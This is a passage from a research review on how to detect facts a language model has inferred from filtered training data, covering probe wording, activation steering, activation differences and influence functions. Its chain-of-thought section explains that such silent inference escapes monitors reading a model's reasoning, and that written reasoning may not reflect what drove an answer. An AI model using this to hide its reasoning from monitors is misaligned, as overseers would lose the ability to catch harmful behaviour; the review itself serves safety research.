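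Letting the model reason first makes the test more sensitive, but a right answer may no longer show that the model learned the fact in training. With reasoning, 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded also became known, and some of these answers may be inferences or good guesses made on the spot. That may not matter to somebody worried about misuse, but somebody who wants to know whether the model made the inference in training needs another test. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding doesn't help, because it needs the passage in which the model read the fact, and an inferred fact has no such passage.

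### When the wording decides

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a more extreme gap. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, one copy saw each fact only as a statement, while the other also saw it as a question, as a dialogue and in two other forms. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same new facts, all written as "The capital of X is Y". The figures show how often each copy then produced the right capital for these new countries.

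| Start of the test sentence | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither copy had seen the last three forms in training. Someone who tested the first copy with only the third form would conclude that it had learned none of the capitals, although it had learned nearly all of them. Training this copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference.

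The ending of the request mattered most. The researchers traced the effect to the model's activations just before the answer. Replacing these activations in the failing list form with those from the successful statement raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Adding a single fixed direction instead raised it to 92.1%, and a direction derived from people's birth years worked almost as well on capitals. An examiner with access to the weights could therefore find such a direction using harmless facts and apply it to questions about a censored one. Nobody seems to have tried this on an inferred fact.

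These results are hard to reconcile with Calderon and colleagues' finding that wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. In *PROOF* (2026), by contrast, neutral changes of wording changed scores in all 18 cases tested, and a concise instruction lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score by 26.5 percentage points even though the facts and answer options stayed the same.

The most likely explanation is that large chat models have practiced answering many forms of question and have seen the facts in Wikipedia worded in many ways. Jang and colleagues' first copy had seen its facts in only one form. Practice would also explain how GPT-3.5 could name City 50337 when no training sentence stated the city's name. Every question about the name was new, but the model had already learned how to answer questions of that kind. By the same reasoning, raw pretrained models may be the worst ones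 to question, and a developer who tests a filtered model before training it to chat could be falsely reassured.

### Reading the chain of thought

OOCR by definition leaves no written steps, so a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can't detect the inference as it happens. It may still detect the conclusion later. For example, a reasoning model asked to plan a weekend in City 50337 might well begin by writing that the city is Paris.

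The two-hop results suggest when monitoring a model's written reasoning would work. If a task needs several inferred facts and the model can't combine them silently, it has to write some of them down, but it may go straight to the answer if the task needs only one. Calderon and colleagues' results also help a monitor, because a model is likely to mention the facts it can recall only by reasoning while it reasons.

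Balesni and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its answer. They doubt that two-hop questions can settle how far to trust monitoring that relies on this reasoning. They recommend testing the monitor directly, by having one model attempt a harmful task while another reads its reasoning and tries to catch it.

*Connecting the Dots* doesn't help here because it tested models without chain of thought. An inexpensive follow-up could finetune a reasoning model on distances from a hidden city, Paris, then set it tasks of increasing length that depend on the city and count how often "Paris" appears in its reasoning before a correct answer. The tasks it completes correctly without mentioning Paris would show how much a monitor misses.

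### Comparing activations before and after training

If finetuning has taught a model something, its activations should differ from those of the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses this difference to find out what the training was about, without access to the training data. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and, for each of the first five token positions, averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the passages. They then inserted these averages into a prompt designed to make the model put them into words, and added them to the activations while the model answered everyday questions.

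Given the results, an investigating agent built on GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the finetuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the two models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

Most of the finetuned models had trained on text that openly discussed the relevant subject. One had trained only on sequences of numbers, which gave it a preference for cats. The agent got full marks for that model too. When the researchers added the average difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced "cat coffee". The number sequences never mention cats, so the method can evidently reveal something that no training document states.

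That is the closest this method has come to finding an inferred fact, but it is still not very close. The number sequences aren't evidence about cats in the way that distances are evidence about Paris, and this was one model out of 33. Wang and colleagues' work on Gemma is a more direct comparison, but its result is discouraging because the words their Tokyo vector favoured were unrelated to the city. The method used on the cat model might do better, and applying it to a model trained on Locations would be a simple next step.

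Monitoring is harder in pretraining than in finetuning. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data mostly removes the traces that finetuning leaves, and nearly all pretraining text is ordinary. The only earlier model available for comparison is also an unfinished one. A developer could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but their activations would differ in many ways unrelated to the censored fact.

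### Tracing answers to training documents

Influence functions start from an answer and look for the training examples that produced it. They estimate how the model's loss on a test question *q* would change if it had trained without a particular example *z*. Retraining the model once for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers approximate the effect with

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

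Here ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on the example changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the question. The score is high when a change in the weights that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and including it corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a language model it also has to be approximated.

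The method is not very good at finding the sources of facts, even plainly stated ones. Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences mentioned both halves of each fact, and they checked how many of these were among the ten the method ranked highest. The best result for any model was 35%, and the best for the model trained on Wikipedia was 26%. With one common version of the method, two thirds of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only half of the fact, including one that read "Buenos Aires, October 23."

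Some of these apparent misses may be correct. If the model answers "Paris" partly because its training data mentions Paris so often, then sentences that merely mention Paris are among the causes. But they don't help someone who wants to know how the model learned a fact.

An inferred fact is even harder to trace, because no single example is responsible for it. If a coin landed heads in 1,200 of 1,500 training examples, deleting one of those 1,200 lowers the share of heads from 80% to 79.99%. Each of the other 1,199 has practically the same effect, so no example stands out in the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately avoided such cases by choosing properties that a model plausibly learns from specific examples rather than from many in combination.

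Dai and colleagues have come closest to tracing inferred knowledge to the training data behind it. For each of 15 kinds of grammatical rule, they used influence functions to rank about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, excluded those that showed the rule directly, and took the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest. Then they retrained the model without those 60,000. Accuracy on the rule fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This happened for every rule in all five models they tried, with a median extra loss of 12 percentage points and a range of 3 to 44.

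The sentences were also specific to the rule. Removing a rule's own indirect evidence typically caused a drop of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another rule's evidence. So influence functions can find scattered evidence if they are used to retrieve a large group of examples instead of a handful, and a developer could in principle delete that group and retrain the model.

Doing this for a censored fact would be harder. Dai and colleagues' models had only 67 million weights, and they had trained on sentences that showed each rule directly, so the rules were never censored. Each search used several hundred pairs of right and wrong sentences, whereas a single fact may provide only a few questions. Sixty thousand sentences are also too many to read, and reading them one by one might reveal nothing, because the filter kept sentences that didn't appear to give the fact away.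 Most importantly, the search has to begin with a question and its right answer. A developer has these for the facts it removed, but not for a dangerous fact that nobody thought to remove or that nobody has yet written down.
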